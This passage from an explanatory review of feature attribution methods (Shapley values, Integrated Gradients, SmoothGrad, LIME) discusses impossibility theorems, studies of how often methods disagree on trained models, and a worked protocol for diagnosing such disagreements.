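The pattern was the same on HELOC and when they altered the highest-ranked features instead. So a benchmark that sets features to zero favors Shapley values over SmoothGrad, because it tests what Shapley values measure. Picard and colleagues' proof about the Deletion test, described earlier, shows that this happens even for linear models.

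The WHO networks' squared errors on test data were only 16% to 17% lower than the linear regression's, so the networks may have been close to linear. If they were, most of the split between the two groups of methods comes from the difference between slopes and contributions, and the experiment provides little evidence about how the methods treat interactions.

### Why a complete attribution can't reveal local behaviour

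A user who sees a large positive Shapley value for income may well conclude that earning a little more would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that conclusions of this kind can be no better than guesses. They make three assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness, relative to a baseline or a distribution of baselines.
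- The method is "linear", in a special sense. If the model is additive, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. Linearity and the dummy property together imply this.
- The possible models are varied enough that one can bend a model near the input without fixing what it does elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

Integrated Gradients and the usual marginal Shapley values meet the first two. Conditional Shapley values can fail the second when features are correlated, because a feature then gets credit for another feature's term.

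The idea behind the proof fits in two functions of one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 1:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 1.5·x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But if we raise x from 1 to 1.1, A rises by 0.1 and B falls by 0.1. B is a simple neural network with a single bend, 1.5·x − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8).

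With more features, we can do the same to each term of an additive model. For any list of attributions, we can choose whether each feature raises, lowers or doesn't affect the output near the input, then adjust the function further away to keep the attributions the same. If the baseline is a distribution, the adjustment must keep each feature's average effect fixed, which is possible as long as some of the distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of the input.

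Now suppose someone designs a test that takes the attribution and answers yes or no to "does raising this feature raise the output nearby?" The test may be as clever as they like, and may even use random numbers. It receives the same attribution for A and for B, so it must say yes equally often for both. Yes is right for A and wrong for B. In the worst case, then,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate

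A person who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability p gets p for both rates, so the test can't guarantee better rates than random guessing.

Because these models are additive, their attributions are unique, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on them exactly. The failure therefore does not come from how a method divides interactions, and agreement between two complete methods is not evidence of how a model behaves near the input.

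Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, where an applicant wants to know which change would improve the decision. The second is finding spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, like the snow in the wolf photographs. Both tasks depend on how the output changes when part of the input changes, which a complete attribution can fail to reveal.

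### How much the theorem should worry users

The most obvious reply is that the theorem describes the worst case. Some network behaves like B, but the user's may behave like A. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail, but not that they usually do, and failure is much less of a concern for a nearly linear model.

The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues for continuing to use these methods, because a scenario in which a method misleads doesn't show that the method does more harm than good. It also reports, from personal experience, that different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, though it acknowledges that this is anecdotal. The post's argument is general and doesn't address the theorem.

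The post's plot of SHAP values for many inputs against a feature's values is a better reply than the toaster. For an additive model, the plot reproduces the feature's curve. The theorem is about a test that uses the attribution for only one input. Someone who computed attributions for B at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 would get 1.05, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and would see that the output had started to fall. For models with interactions, the points scatter around the curve and the pattern is less clear.

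Another reply is that completeness was never meant to describe local behaviour. In B, the feature is responsible for the whole rise from 0 to 1, and an attribution of 1 correctly records this. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses this property to explain a model that predicts complications from signals recorded during an operation. Each signal enters the model as many separate features. The paper adds up the Shapley values within each signal because sums, unlike averages, stay on the scale of the model's output and still account for the whole prediction.

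This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. 

A bank that uses Shapley values to explain a score should not present those values to applicants as advice.

Some researchers have responded by dropping the assumptions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motive for an attribution method that satisfies neither completeness nor linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau would keep only linearity. They choose attributions for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build every other function from these. For features between 0 and 1, their simplest choice gives each feature the model's average output with that feature fixed and the others varying freely. In the running example, the attributions are (1/3, 1/2).

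However, a method can avoid the assumptions without solving the problem. For a model with one feature, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's simplest choice returns the output, which is 1 for both A and B. It also credits unused features. If the model is x2² alone, x1 still gets 1/3.

### What an explanation reveals about the rest of the model

The gradient does tell A from B, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. But it may hold only over a tiny distance. Take

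f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000·x)

This function stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but small, rapid wiggles make its slope vary between −9 and 11. The slope at a single point therefore doesn't show the function's overall trend.

Günther and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. Suppose we know a model's prediction at x and the class of functions the model belongs to. Many functions in that class give the same prediction at x, and an explanation can rule some of them out. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions, as a set, are less able to fit random labels than the original set (an ability known as Rademacher complexity). An explanation that only repeats the prediction rules out no functions, so it is not informative, however faithful it is.

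Whether an explanation is informative depends on what we already know about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| Marginal Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

The proof for gradients starts with any function that fits a set of random labels. We can change the function in a tiny region around x to give it the required gradient there, and it will still fit all the labels. The gradient at x therefore does not rule out any set of labels. Shapley values depend on the model over a much larger region, but only on its average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can satisfy those constraints and still fit any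 labels at other inputs.

Shapley values aren't informative even for additive models if each term can be an arbitrarily deep tree. This is surprising, because attributions are unique for additive models and Shapley values recover each feature's term exactly. From a Shapley value of +60 for income, we know exactly what income contributed for this applicant, but not what the model would do if income were one dollar higher. The criterion for being informative counts only the second kind of knowledge.

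Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation should only account for one decision. They answer that practical methods all probe the model at other inputs, so the results ought to reveal something about those inputs, and that an algorithm is hard to judge from individual explanations in isolation. This should convince users who want to predict or contest other decisions, but their criterion is wrong for a user who only wants the arithmetic of one decision. The criterion is also all-or-nothing, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't distinguish a slightly informative explanation from a very useful one.

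Their remedy is to supply more than the attribution. A developer could state how simple the model is, or guarantee that the explanation is stable nearby. For gradients, such a guarantee says that within a distance r of the input, the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. Suppose the slope for income is 4 points per thousand dollars and δ is 0.1. Then an applicant who earns 5 thousand more can expect 20 points more, give or take

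δ·5² / 2 = 1.25 points

provided that r is at least 5. Without the guarantee, the slope of 4 promises nothing about a raise of any size. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations without such additions are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

### Questions that need something else

People also bring questions to attributions that no row of the opening table answers.

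*Is this feature related to the outcome?* Suppose a sensor reads too high in warm rooms, and a model corrects the reading by subtracting a multiple of the room temperature. The temperature is statistically unrelated to the quantity the model predicts, but it gets a non-zero attribution because the model uses it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP among the methods that give suppressors non-zero attributions. These attributions are correct if the question is what the model uses, but they would mislead a doctor who reads them as a list of risk factors.

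*Can we drop this feature?* It seems safe to drop a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every record in the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that it isn't, with an example in which the data lie on a ring. Four points are enough to see how this can happen. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and let the model be

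f(x1, x2) = x1·(1 − 4·x2²)

The marginal Shapley value of x1 is zero at all four points, even though the output is 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (−1, 0), which differ only in x1. At (1, 0), switching x1 on first lowers the average output by 1, because the marginal definition also averages over impossible inputs such as (1, 1), where the output is −3. Switching x1 on second raises the output by 1. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so they cancel.

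*Which features matter, whichever good model we train?* *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they largely duplicate each other. Many models then fit the data about equally well while relying on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to one model won't be faithful to another. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues has a similar name but a different cause.

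*What should the applicant change?* Local methods don't fully answer this question. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no method that returns a single attribution per input can always point towards a change that works and also be robust, meaning that its attributions never jump between nearly identical inputs. Their counterexamples include LIME, SmoothGrad, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Suppose a model approves anyone whose x is below −1 or above 1, and applicants can change x by at most 1.2. An applicant at −0.5 has to decrease x, and an applicant at 0.5 has to increase it. If the attribution varies smoothly between them, it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no direction, even though at least one change that would lead to approval is within reach. One remedy they discuss is to let a method return several attributions, so that an applicant in the middle could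 see both directions.

### Asking the model directly

Once the question is specific enough, an attribution is often unnecessary. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model repeatedly can outperform many complicated attribution methods at a well-defined task.

In the loan model with the interaction, the applicant scores 430. Shapley values attribute −80 to debt and −180 to missed payments when the baseline is the typical successful applicant. If the applicant wants to know what would happen with debt of 10 instead of 20, we can change that one number and run the model, which gives 540. With no missed payments and the original debt, the model gives 640.

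| Change | Shapley value of the feature | Actual gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Debt from 20 to 10 | −80 | 110 |
| Missed payments from 3 to 0 | −180 | 210 |

The Shapley values understate both gains, because either change alone removes the whole interaction of 60 points, and Shapley values charge each feature for only half of it. Two runs of the model settle the matter, with no need to choose a method. (They still describe only the model, so they don't show what else would change in the applicant's life.)

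Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more runs, but not many. Suppose a lender wants to claim that a slightly higher income never lowers the score of applicants similar to this one. It can draw similar applicants at random, raise the income of each, and look for a fall. If falls occur for a share p of such applicants, the chance of missing them all in n draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the model misbehaves for p = 5% of applicants, 59 random draws bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of features or the type of model. The lender can't rule out rarer failures this way, since a model that misbehaves for one applicant in a million will almost certainly pass.

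The lender must also decide which applicants count as similar and which changes are realistic, much as it would have to choose a baseline for an attribution. But these decisions are easier to explain to an outsider than the choice of a kernel width.

Direct queries are less useful when the developer doesn't know which features to test. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and a developer who has never thought of snow won't test whether the wolf classifier relies on it. An attribution map can suggest that possibility, as LIME's did for the students who looked at the classifier. The developer can then paste the same animals onto grass and run the model again.

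## How often the methods disagree on real models

Attribution methods measure different things, so they can give different attributions for the same prediction. Several studies have measured how often methods disagree on trained models. Their results depend heavily on which methods they compare and how they measure agreement.

### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement. All but one thought the numbers from different methods can't be compared directly, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They instead compare which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these answers into six measures of disagreement.

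Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and we list the features by size:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments, −90 | Debt, −0.8 |
| 2 | Income, +60 | Income, −0.5 |
| 3 | Debt, −50 | Missed payments, −0.3 |
| 4 | Savings, +20 | Savings, +0.2 |
| 5 | Age of account, +5 | Age of account, +0.1 |

Four of the measures use only the top k features, and the other two can use the whole ranking. With k = 3, the results are:

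| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-3 lists, divided by 3 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but only features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but only features with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both methods put in the same order, divided by all pairs | 7/10 |
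| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for the two rankings | 0.6 |

Spearman's coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n features it is

1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two positions. Here d is 2 for debt and for missed payments and 0 for the rest, which gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

The same two attributions can thus score anything from 0 to 1. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what two random rankings would get. For the top k of n features, random rankings have an average feature agreement of k/n and an average rank agreement of 1/n. If a study compares the top 5 of 7 features, any two lists share at least three features and random lists share 71% on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

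### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which makes 15 pairs of methods. They used four datasets:

| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, risk scores of criminal defendants | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees |
| German Credit, loan applicants | 20 | The same four |
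| AG News, sentences from news articles | Words | An LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word |
| Photographs, with a classifier trained on ImageNet | Pixels or segments | ResNet-18, an image network |

They raised the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of features. Random error therefore explains little of what they found.

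On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But the gradient and SmoothGrad disagreed strongly with gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This held for every measure, every k and every model that has gradients. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Rank agreement fell as k grew. Its chance level doesn't depend on k, so the methods must have agreed more about the first few features than the later ones.

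The pairs that agree compute similar quantities. The gradient and SmoothGrad give slopes, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give contributions, which differ from slopes even for a linear model. For logistic regression with an all-zeros baseline, this difference alone can produce the whole pattern of agreement and disagreement, because the two methods in each pair rank the features identically.

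Eight or nine of the 15 pairs of methods in the study compare a slope with a contribution, depending on the version of LIME. A large part of the measured disagreement is therefore a difference of units. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if the gradient and KernelSHAP, one such pair, agreed.

Different units don't explain all of the disagreement. On the news sentences, where k was 11, the gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, even though the gradient gives slopes and gradient × input gives contributions. LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP only 0.2 to 0.4. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, but random rankings would have scored only about 0.02, because 11 words were a quarter of an average sentence.

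The photographs gave the most extreme results. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. But the two pairs ranked different things. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked only a few segments, because the segments came from maps that outline whole objects. Both methods also fit a linear model to the same kind of altered copies, and differ mainly in the weights. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked tens of thousands of individual pixels, and Integrated Gradients gives contributions while SmoothGrad gives slopes. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly on pixels, so feature size seems to matter as well as the choice of method. We can't tell how much, because Krishna and colleagues did not add up the pixel attributions within each segment, which Garreau and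 Mardaoui did when they compared LIME with Integrated Gradients.

### How data scientists choose between conflicting explanations

The interviews covered 25 data scientists, all at US technology or financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of a loan denial. A past bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

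Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for the COMPAS neural network and had to say how much the two attributions in each pair agreed and which one to rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom each pair of methods agreed best, so typical cases would presumably show more disagreement.

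When the attributions conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was on offer, and gradient × input only 7.0%. They gave three main reasons:

- One method is better in general, because of its theory, its stability or a more recent paper (33%).
- One attribution fits their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tables of data (23%).

None of these reasons concerns what the user wants to know. Choosing by intuition can also lead people to reject a correct attribution, such as a map that highlights the snow behind a wolf. Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. One explained that the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline person or a description of the model's immediate local behaviour. That distinction best explains the COMPAS results.

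The paper reports that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements with arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve them. This figure is based on only 14 participants, who said that they meet disagreements in their daily work. Seven of them had personal rules, such as using their favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no answer, and two would measure how faithful each attribution is to the model.

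### Tests with known answers

Disagreement alone does not show which methods are wrong, so some researchers build data or models for which they know each feature's true effect.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, first reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS. They then generated data from an additive formula:

outcome = β0 + β1·g(X1) + … + β12·g(X12) + noise

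The function g could be a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. Other tests used categories. Four features had weak effects (β = 0.1), four medium (0.4) and four strong (1). The researchers trained 200 neural networks on such data. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attributions and its true effects, βj·g(xj), over 1,000 test cases.

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley-based methods followed the true effects closely in all these settings. Gradient × input did well when the effects were linear but only moderately well otherwise. For continuous features, the correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad were scattered around zero.

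We should expect that last result from a correct slope, because a straight-line effect has the same slope for everyone, however large or small the effect is for each person. Koenen and Wright rightly object to earlier studies that used slopes as the true answer for methods that compute contributions, but their own test is just as unfair to the gradient because it judges the gradient against contributions. They also ran a fairer experiment with 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether each method's top ten were the right ones. For straight-line effects, the gradient and SmoothGrad were almost perfect. Slopes suit this task because an unused feature has a slope near zero for everyone, whereas an important feature can have a contribution near zero for anyone whose value is close to the baseline.

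Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Suppose a model adds two features, x1 with an average of 0 and x2 with an average of 2, and we explain the input (1, 2.5):

| Baseline | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 2.5 |
| Averages | 1 | 0.5 |

The top feature changes from x2 to x1. But across many people, the contributions of x2 under the two baselines are perfectly correlated, because they always differ by exactly 2. This is how the same methods can agree closely in Koenen and Wright's test but disagree when their rankings are compared. The effect is large enough that *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, counts changing the settings of one method as a source of disagreement, along with changing the method.

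Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulated data had no interactions or correlated features. Their experiments therefore show that rankings can disagree without either, but not that baselines are the main cause of disagreement on data such as COMPAS, where interactions and correlations may also be present.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas with known terms, including interactions, such as x1 + log(x1·x4). They explained the formulas with LIME, SHAP and three other methods. The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors.

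They also tested models trained on real data. The error here is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the attribution and the true effects point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles:

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Sum of smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Sum of smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
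| FICO credit data | Sum of smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

To compare LIME with the true effects, Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. Like gradient × input, this product can be far from the true effect when the effect is curved. For x², it gives 2x², which is twice the true effect, so some of LIME's errors arise without any interaction between features. LIME also failed to produce an explanation for many of the 2,000 formulas. It succeeded on the simpler ones, which is the only reason its errors appear to shrink as the number of features grows.

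If the model contains an interaction term in x1 and x2, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the method's contributions for x1 and x2 and compare the sum with the value of the term. In the running example, (1/3, 2/3), (½, ½) and even (5, −4) would all get a perfect score. The test measures whether a method assigns the right total to the right group of features. By design, it does not measure how the method divides that total among them.

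Exact marginal Shapley values would have no error in this test, however strong the interactions. Linearity and the dummy property ensure that the attributions to the features in a term add up to exactly the term's difference from its average, and the test adds the average back. SHAP's growing errors must therefore come from the approximations that make it fast enough to run. These errors are a reason for caution when running SHAP on a complicated model with few samples, but they aren't evidence about whether attributions are ambiguous.

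### Whether stronger interactions bring more disagreement

In theory they should. Take the function

f(x1, x2) = 0.2·x1 + c·x1·x2²

with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), where c is the strength of the interaction. Integrated Gradients gives (0.2 + c/3, 2c/3) and Shapley values give (0.2 + c/2, c/2). The two methods differ by c/6 for each feature, so the gap grows in proportion to the interaction.

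Shapley values always rank x1 first. Integrated Gradients also ranks x1 first until c reaches 0.6, then ranks x2 first from there on. Rank correlation would therefore show perfect agreement at c = 0.5 and complete disagreement at c = 0.7, but it would not show the steady growth of the gap between the two methods' attributions on either side of 0.6.

Evidence from trained models is limited. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, and suggest that it may increase with model complexity, but they did not measure interactions. On COMPAS, the network and the logistic regression were both 84% accurate, and on German Credit the network was less accurate, at 70% against 74%. The networks may therefore have contained few interactions that mattered, or some that only fitted noise.

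*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that, in a simulation, an interaction can exist in the process that generated the data or only in the fitted model. A random forest trained on noisy additive data can still contain interactions. The paper's experiments therefore apply the attribution methods to the true function first and then to fitted models, so that a model's errors aren't mistaken for a method's. Koenen and Wright explained only trained networks, which may not have been perfectly additive even though the data were.

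Herbinger and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether interactions cause the disagreement, using data on bicycle rentals. Dividing the data into regions with weaker interactions removed most of the gap between two kinds of feature effect, but their algorithm chose the regions to shrink that gap. A cleaner experiment would keep the baseline, output scale and units fixed, increase the strength of one interaction step by step, and compare only complete methods. None of the studies described here did this, so it is still unknown how much of the disagreement on real models comes from interactions.

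### Language models

Attribution methods have shown low agreement in recent measurements on texts of a few hundred words, which have many more features than a loan application. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model with about 400 million parameters that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. It compares the 20 tokens ranked highest by SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and attention × gradient. The last method multiplies the attention a token receives by the slope of the output with respect to that attention.

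They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average over all pairs of methods was 0.27, which means that two lists of equal length share about 43% of their tokens. Two random lists of 20 tokens from a 200-token text would have an index of about 0.05, so the methods agree much more than they would by chance.

SHAP and LIME agreed almost perfectly on the segments of photographs, but their average index here was only 0.31. Random error may account for part of the difference, because both methods used 1,000 altered copies of each text, which is plenty for a handful of segments but not many for hundreds of tokens.

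Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues also conclude that explanations agree better where the model predicts better. The index was 0.33 for the cancer category, where the model recognised 86% of the abstracts, and 0.17 for a vague "general" category, where it recognised 6%. However, they computed agreement for only five abstracts, one from each category, and the model had classified all five correctly. The index for SHAP and LIME alone ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across these abstracts. Five others might well have shown a different pattern, so the conclusion needs testing on many more.

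Models that generate text raise a further problem, because each new token is a separate prediction with its own attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up over these steps and that the spread of scores varies a lot between methods.

Attribution methods can disagree about individual texts and still support the same conclusion across many texts. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) uses the internal activity of language models to predict recordings of people's brains as they read a Harry Potter story. It compares the words that matter for this prediction with those that matter when the model predicts the next word. With Integrated Gradients, the top words for the two tasks hardly overlapped. Gradient × input and SmoothGrad gave the same result, so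 the finding does not depend on which of these three methods is used.

### Different models that predict equally well

The studies described so far compare several methods on one model, while other research applies one method to several models. In that research, attributions disagree because the models compute different functions, and correct attributions should reflect those differences.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study kept only the cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68%, and compared the models' SHAP values in 93,510 pairs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

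Differences in attributions can affect how people judge a decision. For 200 people in a census dataset, boosted trees and a logistic regression made the same prediction about income, but their top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. The trees relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the regression relied mostly on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the regression and might approve the trees.

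The paper's term for such models, "prediction-equivalent", overstates how alike they are, because they only have to predict the same class. One model could give an applicant a 51% chance of repaying and another 99%, and they would count as equivalent because both would approve the loan. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, their marginal Shapley values would be identical.

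Two other features of the study make its results harder to interpret. First, it computed Shapley values with TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the regression. These programs can differ in their output scale and in how they define an absent feature, so some of the gap between trees and regression may come from the programs. When the study used LIME for all the models, on five of the datasets, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Second, the study reports a perfect rank correlation (1.000) between boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds, and presents this as proof that models of the same kind agree. But it used the default settings of XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and these involve no random sampling. Changing the seed therefore has no effect, and the study was probably comparing identical models.

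Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and a logistic regression can't. Interactions surely explain part of the gap, but the paper also claims that the gap disappears if the true function is additive. The function x1² + x2 is a counterexample, because it is additive and a linear model still can't fit the square.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) varied the number of interactions directly, in 81 simulated datasets that also differed in the number of features, the correlations between them and the number of squared terms. For each dataset, it compared ten of the best models, all within three percentage points of the best one's accuracy. Each additional interaction lowered the models' agreement about predictions by 16.9%, but had no significant effect on their agreement about explanations. Only the correlation between features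 significantly affected agreement about explanations, and its effect was small. The apparent contradiction with Thackshanaramana may arise because the simulations compared rankings averaged over a whole dataset, where opposite effects on different people can cancel.

The same simulations suggest that disagreement between models' SHAP rankings can help show how accurate those rankings are. The more the ten models' rankings agreed on a dataset, the closer they were to the rankings computed from the true function, with a correlation of 0.79 over the datasets. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging the rankings' accuracy, with a correlation of 0.09.

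Correlated features can reverse a ranking even between two models of the same kind. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable rankings after retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets, and explains how this comes about in boosted trees. The program adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use takes most of the credit, and little is left for the other. In the paper's simplest model, the ratio between their attributions is

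1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the features. At ρ = 0.9, one feature gets about five times as much as the other, and chance decides which. The paper gives the example of income and the ratio of debt to income in a credit model. Over 20 rounds of training, SHAP might name income as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Each attribution would be right about its own model, so switching from SHAP to another method would not tell the lender which factor matters more to repayment.

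## What to do when two attributions disagree

Two attributions of the same prediction can differ because of the set-up, numerical error, methods that measure different things, or an interaction that they divide differently. It makes sense to check these causes in that order, because the early checks are cheap and the later ones mean little without them. Take the function

f(x1, x2, x3) = 3·x1 + x2·x3²

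with the explained input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 4, and three methods give:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose someone has to report whether x2 or x3 mattered more.

### Check the output, the features and the baseline

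Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating disagreements. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and compare with the same baseline. They would call the disagreement substantive only if all three match and both methods are accurate enough.

Changing the baseline or output scale alone can change the attributions. For instance, with a baseline of (0, 1, 0), both complete methods would give (3, 0, 1).

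Programs can also group features differently. One might treat x2 and x3 as a single feature while the other keeps them apart. Adding up the finer attributions makes the two lists easier to compare. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x2 and x3 a total of 1, so they disagree only about how to divide it. (This comparison is not always exact. For x1·x2·x3, the Shapley values of x2 and x3 add up to ⅔, but a program that merges them into one feature gives it ½.)

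### Check the numerical error

With ten steps, Integrated Gradients gives (3, 0.385, 0.77), with the same errors as in the running example. This time the total of 4.155 is within 4% of the correct 4, so it passes the 5% check, even though the two disputed attributions are each 15.5% too high. It passes because x1's large, exact contribution makes the error a small share of the total. Doubling the steps exposes the error, because the two attributions fall to 0.359 and 0.718.

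Sampled Shapley values always pass the completeness check, so repeated runs are needed to measure their sampling error. With ten random orders, the standard error for x2 is 0.16, so a run could easily give 0.3 for x2 and seem to confirm Integrated Gradients. With 1,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.016, which is small enough to distinguish the Shapley value of ½ from the Integrated Gradients value of ⅓.

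### Check that both methods measure the same thing

Koenen and Wright argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some explanations are better than others. They sort the methods into four groups by what each is meant to measure.

Here the gradient's total of 6 shows that it measures something different from the other two methods. It lists slopes, while they divide the rise of 4 among the features. Once the user has said which of the two they want, they can ignore the other. The methods agree on x1 partly by luck, because a slope and a contribution are equal when the effect is linear and the feature has changed by exactly 1.

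### Measure the interaction

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still disagree after these checks. To see which features the disagreement can affect, we can switch each feature on alone, starting from the baseline, and then switch each one off alone, starting from the explained input:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise when only this feature is switched on | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall when only this feature is switched off | 3 | 1 | 1 |
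| Gap | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The contribution of x1 is 3 in both attributions, but the contributions of x2 and x3 depend on which attribution is used. For each feature, the difference between the two contributions is the gap between its full and pure effects, which Herbinger and colleagues used to choose their regions. With a single baseline, this gap is the sum of all the interaction terms that involve the feature.

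If those terms all have the same sign, the two measurements also bound the attributions a method can reasonably give. Any complete method that divides each interaction among its members, without negative shares, must give x2 an attribution between 0 and 1. The user can therefore report that x1 accounts for 3 of the 4 points and ranks first, and that the order of x2 and x3 depends on the method. The check takes 2n + 2 runs of the model for n features, or 42 for twenty features, far fewer than exact Shapley values need.

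A gap proves that a feature interacts, but two methods can still agree. If the second term were x2·x3, for example, the gaps would be the same and both methods would give ½ each.

The absence of a gap proves even less, because interactions can cancel. Consider

3·x1 + x1·x2² − x1·x3

Shapley values give x1 an attribution of 3, and Integrated Gradients gives it 2.83. Changing x1 alone does not reveal an interaction, since switching it on adds 3 to the output and switching it off removes 3. Switching on x1 and x2 together would reveal one, because the output rises by 4, although it rises by 3 for x1 alone and 0 for x2 alone.

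The check also uses only inputs where every feature has either its baseline value or its explained value. Integrated Gradients uses slopes at points between them as well. Consider

3·x1 + 6·x2·(1 − x2)·x3

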